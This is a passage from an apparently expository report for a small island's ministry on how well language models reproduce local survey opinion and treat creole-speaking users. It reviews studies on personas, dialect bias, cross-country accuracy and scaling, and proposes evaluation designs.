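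One objection to this argument is that some differences are real. Many Haitians might call themselves hardworking, and a model that avoided the word would also misrepresent them. A test should therefore compare how often, for whom, and in what situations the model and people in the group use the description. If 25% of Haitian writers' characters are described as hardworking and 60% of the model's are, the model is exaggerating. If the shares are similar, the model's use of the word is not by itself evidence of a stereotype.

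### Whether richer personas help

Models may produce caricatures because testers give them so little information. A model that is given only a person's age, sex and language has little to use except what is typical of the group. If this explanation is right, a life story or a real interview would let the model portray an individual.

There is some evidence that detailed data about real people improves simulations of them. Bang and colleagues cite work by Park and colleagues (2026), who improved simulations by basing them on interviews with real people. Suchecki and Florès describe 19 studies by Peng and colleagues (2026) of "digital twins", in which a model imitates a particular person using detailed data about them. More data made the differences between twins more realistic. However, the twins still varied less than people did, and the average correlation between a twin's answers and the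 person's was only about 0.2, which means the twins' answers account for about 4% of the variation between people.

Invented life stories seem to help less, because much of the variety they add is noise. When Bang and colleagues gave the model Qwen3.8-27B such stories or told it to avoid stereotypes, its opinions on unrelated issues became less tightly linked, more like people's, but it also contradicted itself more. When asked the same question twice, personas using these and similar remedies switched sides 14.9 to 18.1% of the time, compared with 8.1% for people asked again after ten days. When the researchers adjusted the model's probabilities to make its answers consistent, most of the improvement disappeared.

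Bang and colleagues had more success by giving each persona a few random, fixed quirks, such as being more conservative on climate policy than others in the same party. With these quirks, Qwen's answers on one survey were almost as stable as people's, and the links between its opinions on unrelated issues were about 1.1 times as strong. The method was less reliable for GPT-6.1-Sol. In one of two comparisons, telling that model that people hold mixed views worked better. Random quirks can make a simulated population more varied, but they contain no information about what islanders disagree on. The method also needs survey results for each group to adjust the answers, so it can't replace a survey of the island.

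Adding demographic details to a persona does not reliably prevent stereotyped portrayals. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and Fagni, 2026) tested two models on American data from the World Values Survey, using more than 70,000 respondent-question pairs. Giving personas several traits did not clearly improve results overall, and the distortions disproportionately affected a few questions and underrepresented groups.

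In Wang and colleagues' study, giving the model a typical name instead of the label "Black man" or "Black woman" usually made its answers more like those of group members. Names helped less for white people. On the island, creole and English speakers may share surnames, and then the model couldn't infer from a name which language someone speaks at home.

If the ministry wants to try interviews, it can check whether they add anything about the individual. It would interview 100 islanders, withhold their answers to some survey questions, and have the model predict those answers from each person's interview. It would then repeat the test, replacing each person's interview with that of another islander of similar age, sex and language. If the predictions are just as accurate after the swap, the model has learned only about the group from the interviews, and the ministry would have little reason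 to send such personal transcripts to a foreign company.

### How models reply to people who write in a dialect

Parents who use the assistant won't give it a persona, but it can infer something about them from how they write. In *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024) tested how GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 reply to ten varieties of English, including Jamaican English, using about 50 everyday messages in each. GPT-3.5's replies to American English messages contained 78% as many of that variety's distinctive features as the messages did, compared with only 2% for Jamaican English.

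Native speakers then rated 879 replies. On average, they rated GPT-3.5's replies to the eight other varieties 25% more demeaning, 19% more stereotyping and 15% more condescending than its replies to standard American and British English, and its comprehension 9% worse. Replies to Jamaican English were among the most demeaning and condescending. Asking the models to imitate the writer's style didn't solve the problem. When imitating, GPT-4 understood the messages better than GPT-3.5, but its replies to the eight varieties were 14% more stereotyping.

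The Jamaican messages came from private letters and the American and British ones from the discussion site Reddit, so some of the difference may reflect the type of message. There were also only about 14 raters for each variety, and they came from an online platform whose users live mainly in Europe and North America.

Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, avoided the first problem by giving ten models 260 sentences with the same meaning in four varieties, including Nigerian Pidgin, which takes most of its vocabulary from English. They measured how likely each model was to apply particular adjectives to the writer as a tenant, neighbour or roommate. Compared with standard American English, Pidgin raised the probability of "foreign" for a neighbour by 135% and of "corrupt" for a tenant by 68%.

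But Pidgin also made many positive adjectives more likely. In the tenant test, "reliable" rose more than "unreliable". Relative to the average rise for positive words, negative words became only about 2 to 9% more likely, depending on the situation, compared with about 29 to 37% for African American English. The results may therefore partly reflect the models' difficulty processing Pidgin rather than a consistent bias against its speakers, although "foreign" and "corrupt" still suggest specific stereotypes.

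A language model also wrote the Pidgin sentences, and two native speakers of Nigerian English checked them. This may matter because *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models underuse the grammar of African American English when they write it.

The evidence on African American English is more consistent. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026), 16 of 19 models rated its speakers as less intelligent, and 18 rated them as more toxic. Only 121 of the 304 individual tests were statistically significant, but every model had at least one significant result.

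The ministry can run a similar check with requests that parents might send. Islanders would write 40 requests in creole, and bilingual islanders would translate them into English without changing the content. After the assistant has answered both versions, translators would put all the replies into one language so that raters can't tell which version each reply answers. Other islanders would then rate how useful, respectful and condescending the replies are. They should also note whether the assistant assumes, without any basis in the request, that the parent is poor, religious or uneducated.

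## Comparing a result with what earlier tests have found

Suppose the ministry's tester scores a model on 30 of the island's survey questions, and the average of 1 − JSD is 0.70. Results for other societies can help the ministry judge whether that score is good. Four studies from 2026 each cover at least 17 societies, but they tested models on different tasks, and none reports a score for a small Caribbean state.

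| Study | What the researchers asked for | Models | Societies | Small states included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jian and colleagues | Answers as described people, to 160 survey questions | Nine open models from 2023 and 2024 | 59 countries | Andorra, Cyprus, Maldives |
| Ziems and colleagues | Answers of narrowly defined groups | 85 research models and 35 open models | 17 countries and territories | None |
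| Powdthavee and Geiger | An estimate of one figure about climate action | GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick | 125 countries | Not listed |
| Wightman and colleagues | Default answers to 45 survey questions | Ten commercial models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 | 29 European countries and Israel | Cyprus, Estonia, Iceland, Montenegro |

### Higher scores for richer countries

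Only Jian and colleagues report the same kind of score as the ministry's tester. Average accuracy ranged from 0.538 for Qwen2.5-3B to 0.739 for GLM-4-9B, and each model scored 0.096 to 0.140 higher on its best country than on its worst. Models did better on Australia, North America and Europe than on Egypt, Jordan and Iraq. For most models, accuracy rose with a country's income per person, internet use and World Bank governance ratings. Jian and colleagues also found clear gaps between countries with a second international survey, which covered 20 countries and topics such as health and the environment.

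The researchers also measured how much real groups of people differ, which gives a yardstick for these scores. Groups that matched on other traits but lived in different countries had an average JSD of 0.478, so using one group's answers to predict the other's would score about 0.52. Groups from the same country that differed only in sex had an average JSD of 0.214, which corresponds to a score of 0.79. The comparison is rough because the averages weight the questions differently, but the weakest models did little better than answers from another country, and the best did worse than answers from the other sex in the same country. A score of 0.70 on the island would be respectable for one of these models, but survey answers from a neighbouring society could easily score higher.

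The scores also depend heavily on how developers finish training a model. The chat version of Llama-2-7B scored 0.642, while another version of the same base model scored 0.828. Both versions started with the same information about the world, but the difference between their scores is larger than the gap between countries for any of the nine models. The second version may score higher because it spreads its probability over more answer options, which raises the score wherever people disagree.

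More than 95% of Iraqis say they trust their family completely, compared with about 60% of Americans. GLM-4-9B predicted about 40% for both countries. Across the whole survey, its predictions for Iraqis were closer to the real American answers than to the Iraqi ones on more than half the questions. Jian and colleagues interpret this as a pull towards American opinion. They may be right, but 40% is below both figures, and a prediction spread across the answer options is automatically closer to the country where people disagree more.

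A model that spreads probability evenly across the options could produce part of the gap between rich and poor countries. Such uniform answers scored 0.96 on the islanders' views of religion, where none of the four options had more than 40%. In a society where 95% choose the first option and the others get 3%, 1% and 1%, they would score only 0.57. If people in poorer countries agree more about religion and family, a model with no information about any country would score worse for them. The researchers found no consistent link between accuracy and how much a country's demographic groups differ. That does not rule out this explanation, because Iraqi men and women can give the same nearly unanimous answer. Scoring uniform answers for every country would show how much of the gap they account for.

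Newer models show a similar pattern. Wightman and colleagues compared each model's most frequent answer with every respondent's answer. Their score for one question is

$$1 - \frac{|a_{\text{person}} - a_{\text{model}}|}{R}$$

where $R$ is the number of answer options. Average scores ranged from 0.58 for GPT-5.5 to 0.75 for Claude Opus 4.7. The highest and lowest countries, Sweden and Bulgaria, were 0.09 apart when the researchers averaged across models. People with more education and income also scored higher, and Muslims scored lowest of all the social groups. Eriksson and colleagues likewise found larger errors for less developed societies.

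The European study's ranking of models should be read with caution because its score favours answers in the middle of the scale. If people's answers are spread evenly over a five-point scale, a model that always answers 3 scores 0.76 and one that always answers 1 scores 0.60. Claude Opus 4.7 tended to choose midpoints, which may explain part of its lead. The researchers also scored an imaginary model that always picks the midpoint, and concluded that this effect does not explain the main differences between social groups.

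Demographic differences explain little of the variation between countries in how well a model fits. When Wightman and colleagues weighted every national sample to have roughly the same mix of age, education, income, religion and other traits, the standard deviation between countries fell only from 0.0249 to 0.0241 for GPT-5.5. The largest fall for any model was 0.0025. A ministry therefore cannot work out how well a model fits its island from census data alone. Country mattered less for most models when the researchers used only 21 questions about abstract personal values, so the result also depends on which questions are used to measure values.

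GPT-5.5 dates from April 2026, and the strongest models of late 2026 are newer. A ministry considering one of these newer models would have to run the comparison again.

### Language, local information and further training

Jian and colleagues also tried several ways to improve their models' predictions. In one, they questioned personas from Chinese-, Arabic- and Spanish-speaking countries in those languages. Accuracy usually rose, but it fell for the Llama-3 models in Arabic and for Qwen2.5-3B in Spanish.

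The effect was large on a question asking people to choose between freedom and security, where 90% of Jordanians preferred security and 70% of Americans preferred freedom. For Jordanian personas, Qwen2.5-72B gave freedom a probability of 100% when prompted in English, but gave security 79% when prompted in Arabic. The Arabic prompt brought the model much closer to Jordanian opinion, but this does not show that the model distinguishes Jordan from other Arabic-speaking countries. Researchers studying an island that shares its creole with a neighbour would need to check separately whether the model distinguishes between the two. The three languages also have official questionnaires and far more written text than a creole.

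Supplying survey answers worked more reliably. The researchers gave the models a group's real answers to three other questions, such as how many of its members consider religion very important. When a simple keyword search chose the three questions, GLM-4-9B's accuracy rose from 0.739 to 0.768. The gap between its best and worst countries shrank from 0.140 to 0.082, and poorer countries tended to gain more. Llama-3-8B improved from 0.628 to 0.711, although Llama-2-7B got worse. Letting a model expand the search query could widen the gap between countries, as it did for Qwen2.5-7B, from 0.102 to 0.149.

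This is encouraging for a small society, because a short survey could improve predictions for questions it left out, though a survey is still needed. The three answers may also help mainly by showing how strongly a group agrees, which would make a vague prediction more precise without adding much information about the culture. To find out, the island's tester could use the same three answers in an ordinary regression and check whether the language model predicts answers to the remaining questions better than the regression does.

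Training on text in a particular language had smaller effects. Jian and colleagues tested versions of Llama-2-7B that developers had trained further on Arabic, Japanese, Russian, Serbian, Thai or Turkish. Average accuracy improved for all six language groups. The average gain for Arabic was about 1.6%, but results varied among Arabic-speaking societies, with accuracy rising 3.4% in Morocco and falling 1.2% in Jordan.

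Agarwal and colleagues found that India's regional models, which developers build for local languages, were no closer to Indian values than global models were. A model's fluency in a language is a poor guide to whether it reflects the speakers' values, partly because developers can produce training text in a new language by translating English, as the Sri Lankan project did. If a supplier offers the island's ministry a model that writes excellent creole, the ministry still has to compare the model's answers with the islanders'.

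Developers also train models on ratings of which of two replies is better. Jian and colleagues tried two methods of this preference training, with ratings from people and from an AI model, and found no systematic improvement. Mistral-7B's accuracy fell from 0.627 to between 0.533 and 0.579. Human ratings generally reduced accuracy less than AI ratings did. But all the ratings came from a general dataset about helpful and harmless replies, so the experiment provides little evidence about what would happen if islanders rated replies to island parents.

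### Whether larger models will close the gap

Ziems and colleagues tested whether growth alone makes models better at predicting opinions. They used 85 models of different sizes and computing power, all trained on the same collection of web text. More computing power steadily reduced the error in predicting survey answers and explained 85% of the differences in error between models.

They then tested whether, among 35 existing models, those with better scores on general tests, such as reasoning and factual knowledge, also predicted opinions better. General ability explained 60% of the differences in how well models predicted opinion in Canada, but only 8% in Myanmar and 6% in Pakistan. Developers who improve a model's general abilities can therefore expect it to predict Canadian opinion better, but they can be much less sure of the same improvement for Pakistan.

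The amount of text that mentions each society may explain why. For each society, the researchers counted how often the names of ten large cities appeared in a sample of one billion tokens, the words and word fragments that models process. The more often the names appeared, the more closely models' skill at predicting opinions followed their general ability, with a rank correlation of 0.8. This shows that general progress carries over more dependably to societies that appear more often, but not that models are more accurate for them. With only 17 societies, the correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.9.

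Myanmar is also a reason for some optimism. In the controlled experiment, its error fell steadily with more computing power, and Ziems and colleagues estimate that 83 times as much could bring it close to zero. Their calculation subtracts 0.25 from the error for each tenfold increase in computing power, starting from 0.48. But the general formula in their paper relates the logarithm of the error to the logarithm of computing power. If the slope of −0.25 belongs to that formula, the error would fall to

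$$0.48 \times 83^{-0.25} \approx 0.16$$

which is a large improvement but still well above zero.

These projections are for models that developers have not yet trained to be chat assistants. That training often makes a model's answers less varied, which can cancel the benefit of size. Among the chat models that Jian and colleagues tested, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama-3 scored 0.623 and the 8-billion-parameter version scored 0.628.

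Counting place names would also work badly for a small island. It may have only one town, and most mentions of that town may come from hotel websites. The ministry would learn more by measuring how much text islanders themselves have written, in English as well as in creole.

### The best case for using models where data are scarce

The most encouraging result comes from Powdthavee and Geiger. Their survey asked people whether they would give 1% of their household income to fight global warming, and what share of others in their country they thought would do so. The researchers had models estimate the average answer to the second question in each of 125 countries. A prompt might describe a country's income, education and climate, state that 62% of its people were willing to contribute, and ask what share people there thought were willing.

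Claude 3.5 Haiku missed by 4.6 percentage points on average. Two regression methods missed by 4.7 and 4.8 points, even though they had learned from the real answers of 80% of the countries. Matching them is impressive for a small, inexpensive model with no such examples in its prompt. An error of 5 points may well be good enough for a ministry that has one survey figure and wants a reasonable estimate of another.

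The method may suit small states, including islands with almost no written record, because it relies little on what a model has read about a country. The survey results were public before developers finished collecting Claude 3.5 Haiku's training data, so the researchers checked whether the model had memorised them. When they attached the wrong country's name to a set of figures, the average error changed by less than one point, so the model seems to have worked mainly from the figures it was given.

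Without the survey figures, the result is much weaker. Given only a country's name, Claude 3.5 Haiku missed by 7.6 points. The regression explained about 59% of the variation between countries and missed by about 4.8 points, so guessing the world average everywhere would miss by roughly

$$\frac{4.8}{\sqrt{1-0.59}} \approx 7.5 \text{ points}$$

This is an approximation, and the model did not have the world average. But it suggests that, for this question, knowing only a country's name was little more useful than knowing what people believe worldwide.

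The choice of model mattered too. With all the information, Llama 4 Maverick was off by 7 points, GPT-4o mini by 13 and Gemini 2.5 Flash by 15. GPT-4o mini did better with only the country's name, because when it had all the information it relied too heavily on how many people were personally willing to pay. A ministry that picked a model without testing it could therefore make its estimates worse by supplying good local data.

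Errors were larger in poorer and less connected countries for all four models. Internet use explained 8 to 24% of the variation in error, depending on the model, and income explained 11 to 27%. Most of the variation had other causes, and Llama 4 Maverick's errors were lowest in Europe and Africa. A model may therefore still predict a particular low-income country well. The study covers only people's beliefs about others on one issue, so a ministry interested in child-rearing would need to repeat the test with its own questions.

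### Does population size itself matter?

None of the four studies tests whether accuracy depends on population size. The European results suggest that a small population does not by itself determine accuracy. Wightman and colleagues chart country scores without printing the numbers, and the charts appear to place Iceland near the top and Montenegro near the bottom, although both have well under a million inhabitants. Iceland is richer and has a larger written record. Jian and colleagues show their country scores only on a map, where Andorra is too small to judge reliably.

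A simple correlation between population and accuracy could easily mislead. Small countries with good survey data tend to be rich, because surveys are expensive. If $\beta_N$ is the true effect of a tenfold larger population and $\beta_G$ that of a tenfold higher income per person, a comparison that ignores income will find

$$b = \beta_N + \beta_G\,\delta$$

where $\delta$ is the average change in the logarithm of income when population rises tenfold. Suppose a tenfold larger population truly adds 0.02 to a model's score and a tenfold higher income adds 0.04. If countries with a tenth of the population have about three times the income, $\delta$ is −0.5 and $b$ is 0.02 − 0.02 = 0. The study would find no effect of population, even though a small, poor island suffers from both disadvantages.

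The written record requires different treatment. Income is a separate influence on accuracy, but a shortage of text is partly a result of having few people to write it. Removing the effect of text from the analysis would therefore remove one of the main ways in which population could matter. A tester can deal with this by running a regression twice, with and without a measure of text:

$$A_{cq} = \alpha_q + \beta_1\log N_c + \beta_2\log G_c + \beta_3 I_c + \beta_4\log T_c + \beta_5 B_{cq} + u_c + \varepsilon_{cq}$$

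$A_{cq}$ is the model's score for country $c$ on question $q$, and $\alpha_q$ allows some questions to be harder than others. $N_c$ is population, $G_c$ income per person, $I_c$ the share of people online and $T_c$ the amount of text by and about the society. $B_{cq}$ is the score that uniform answers would get, and including it adjusts for how much people agree. $u_c$ covers everything else about a country, and $\varepsilon_{cq}$ is the remaining error. Before scoring, the tester should match the surveys' effective sample sizes.

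If population has an effect only when $T_c$ is left out, small societies probably score worse because they have less text, and more local writing might help. If the effect remains when $T_c$ is included, the cause may be something else related to population size, or $T_c$ may be a poor measure of text.

Existing data are too limited for a precise answer. Jian and colleagues' benchmark includes only three small states. GLM-4-9B's country scores have a standard deviation of about 0.036, so the difference between three small states and the other 56 countries has a margin of error of about ±0.04, before any adjustment for income or text. That is more than a quarter of the gap between the model's best and worst country scores. Having 160 questions does not solve this problem, because they all come from the same three small states.

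A comparison of similar countries of different sizes would be easier to interpret. The European study already has data for three suitable pairs, and the AmericasBarometer has data for one in the Caribbean.

| Small state | Larger partner | What they share | An important difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyprus | Greece | Greek, Orthodox Christianity | Cyprus also has a large written record in English |
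| Iceland | Norway | High income, near-universal internet use, Lutheran tradition | Language |
| Montenegro | Serbia | Closely related languages, Orthodox Christianity | Ethnic and religious mix |
| Grenada | Jamaica | English as the official language, creole speech | Income |

Cyprus and Greece are a particularly informative pair because a model that reads Greek well can use it for both. A lower score for Cyprus would therefore suggest a lack of information about Cypriots rather than poor language skills. In the first three pairs, the larger country has roughly 10 to 15 times as many people as the smaller one, while Jamaica has about 25 times as many as Grenada.

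Four pairs would still give only a rough answer. If the differences in score within pairs have a standard deviation of 0.03, the average of four has a margin of error of about ±0.05. Reducing that to ±0.015 would take about 18 pairs. The surveys mentioned in this report cover around 19 small states, counting Mauritius, Seychelles and Cabo Verde in Afrobarometer, so such a study might just be possible. It would be less precise if several Caribbean islands had to share Jamaica as their partner. The tester would also have to compare each pair on questions from the same survey.

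The ministry can use the same approach on a smaller scale. It can run its chosen model with the same prompts for the island, a larger neighbour and a rich, well-documented country, using only questions included in all three surveys. Suppose uniform answers score about the same in all three places, and the model scores 0.70 for the island, 0.71 for the neighbour and 0.85 for the rich country. The model's weakness is then regional, and local text or survey data from either island might help. If the model instead scores 0.85 for the neighbour, the ministry should look for a cause specific to its own island, such as missing information or an unusual survey result.
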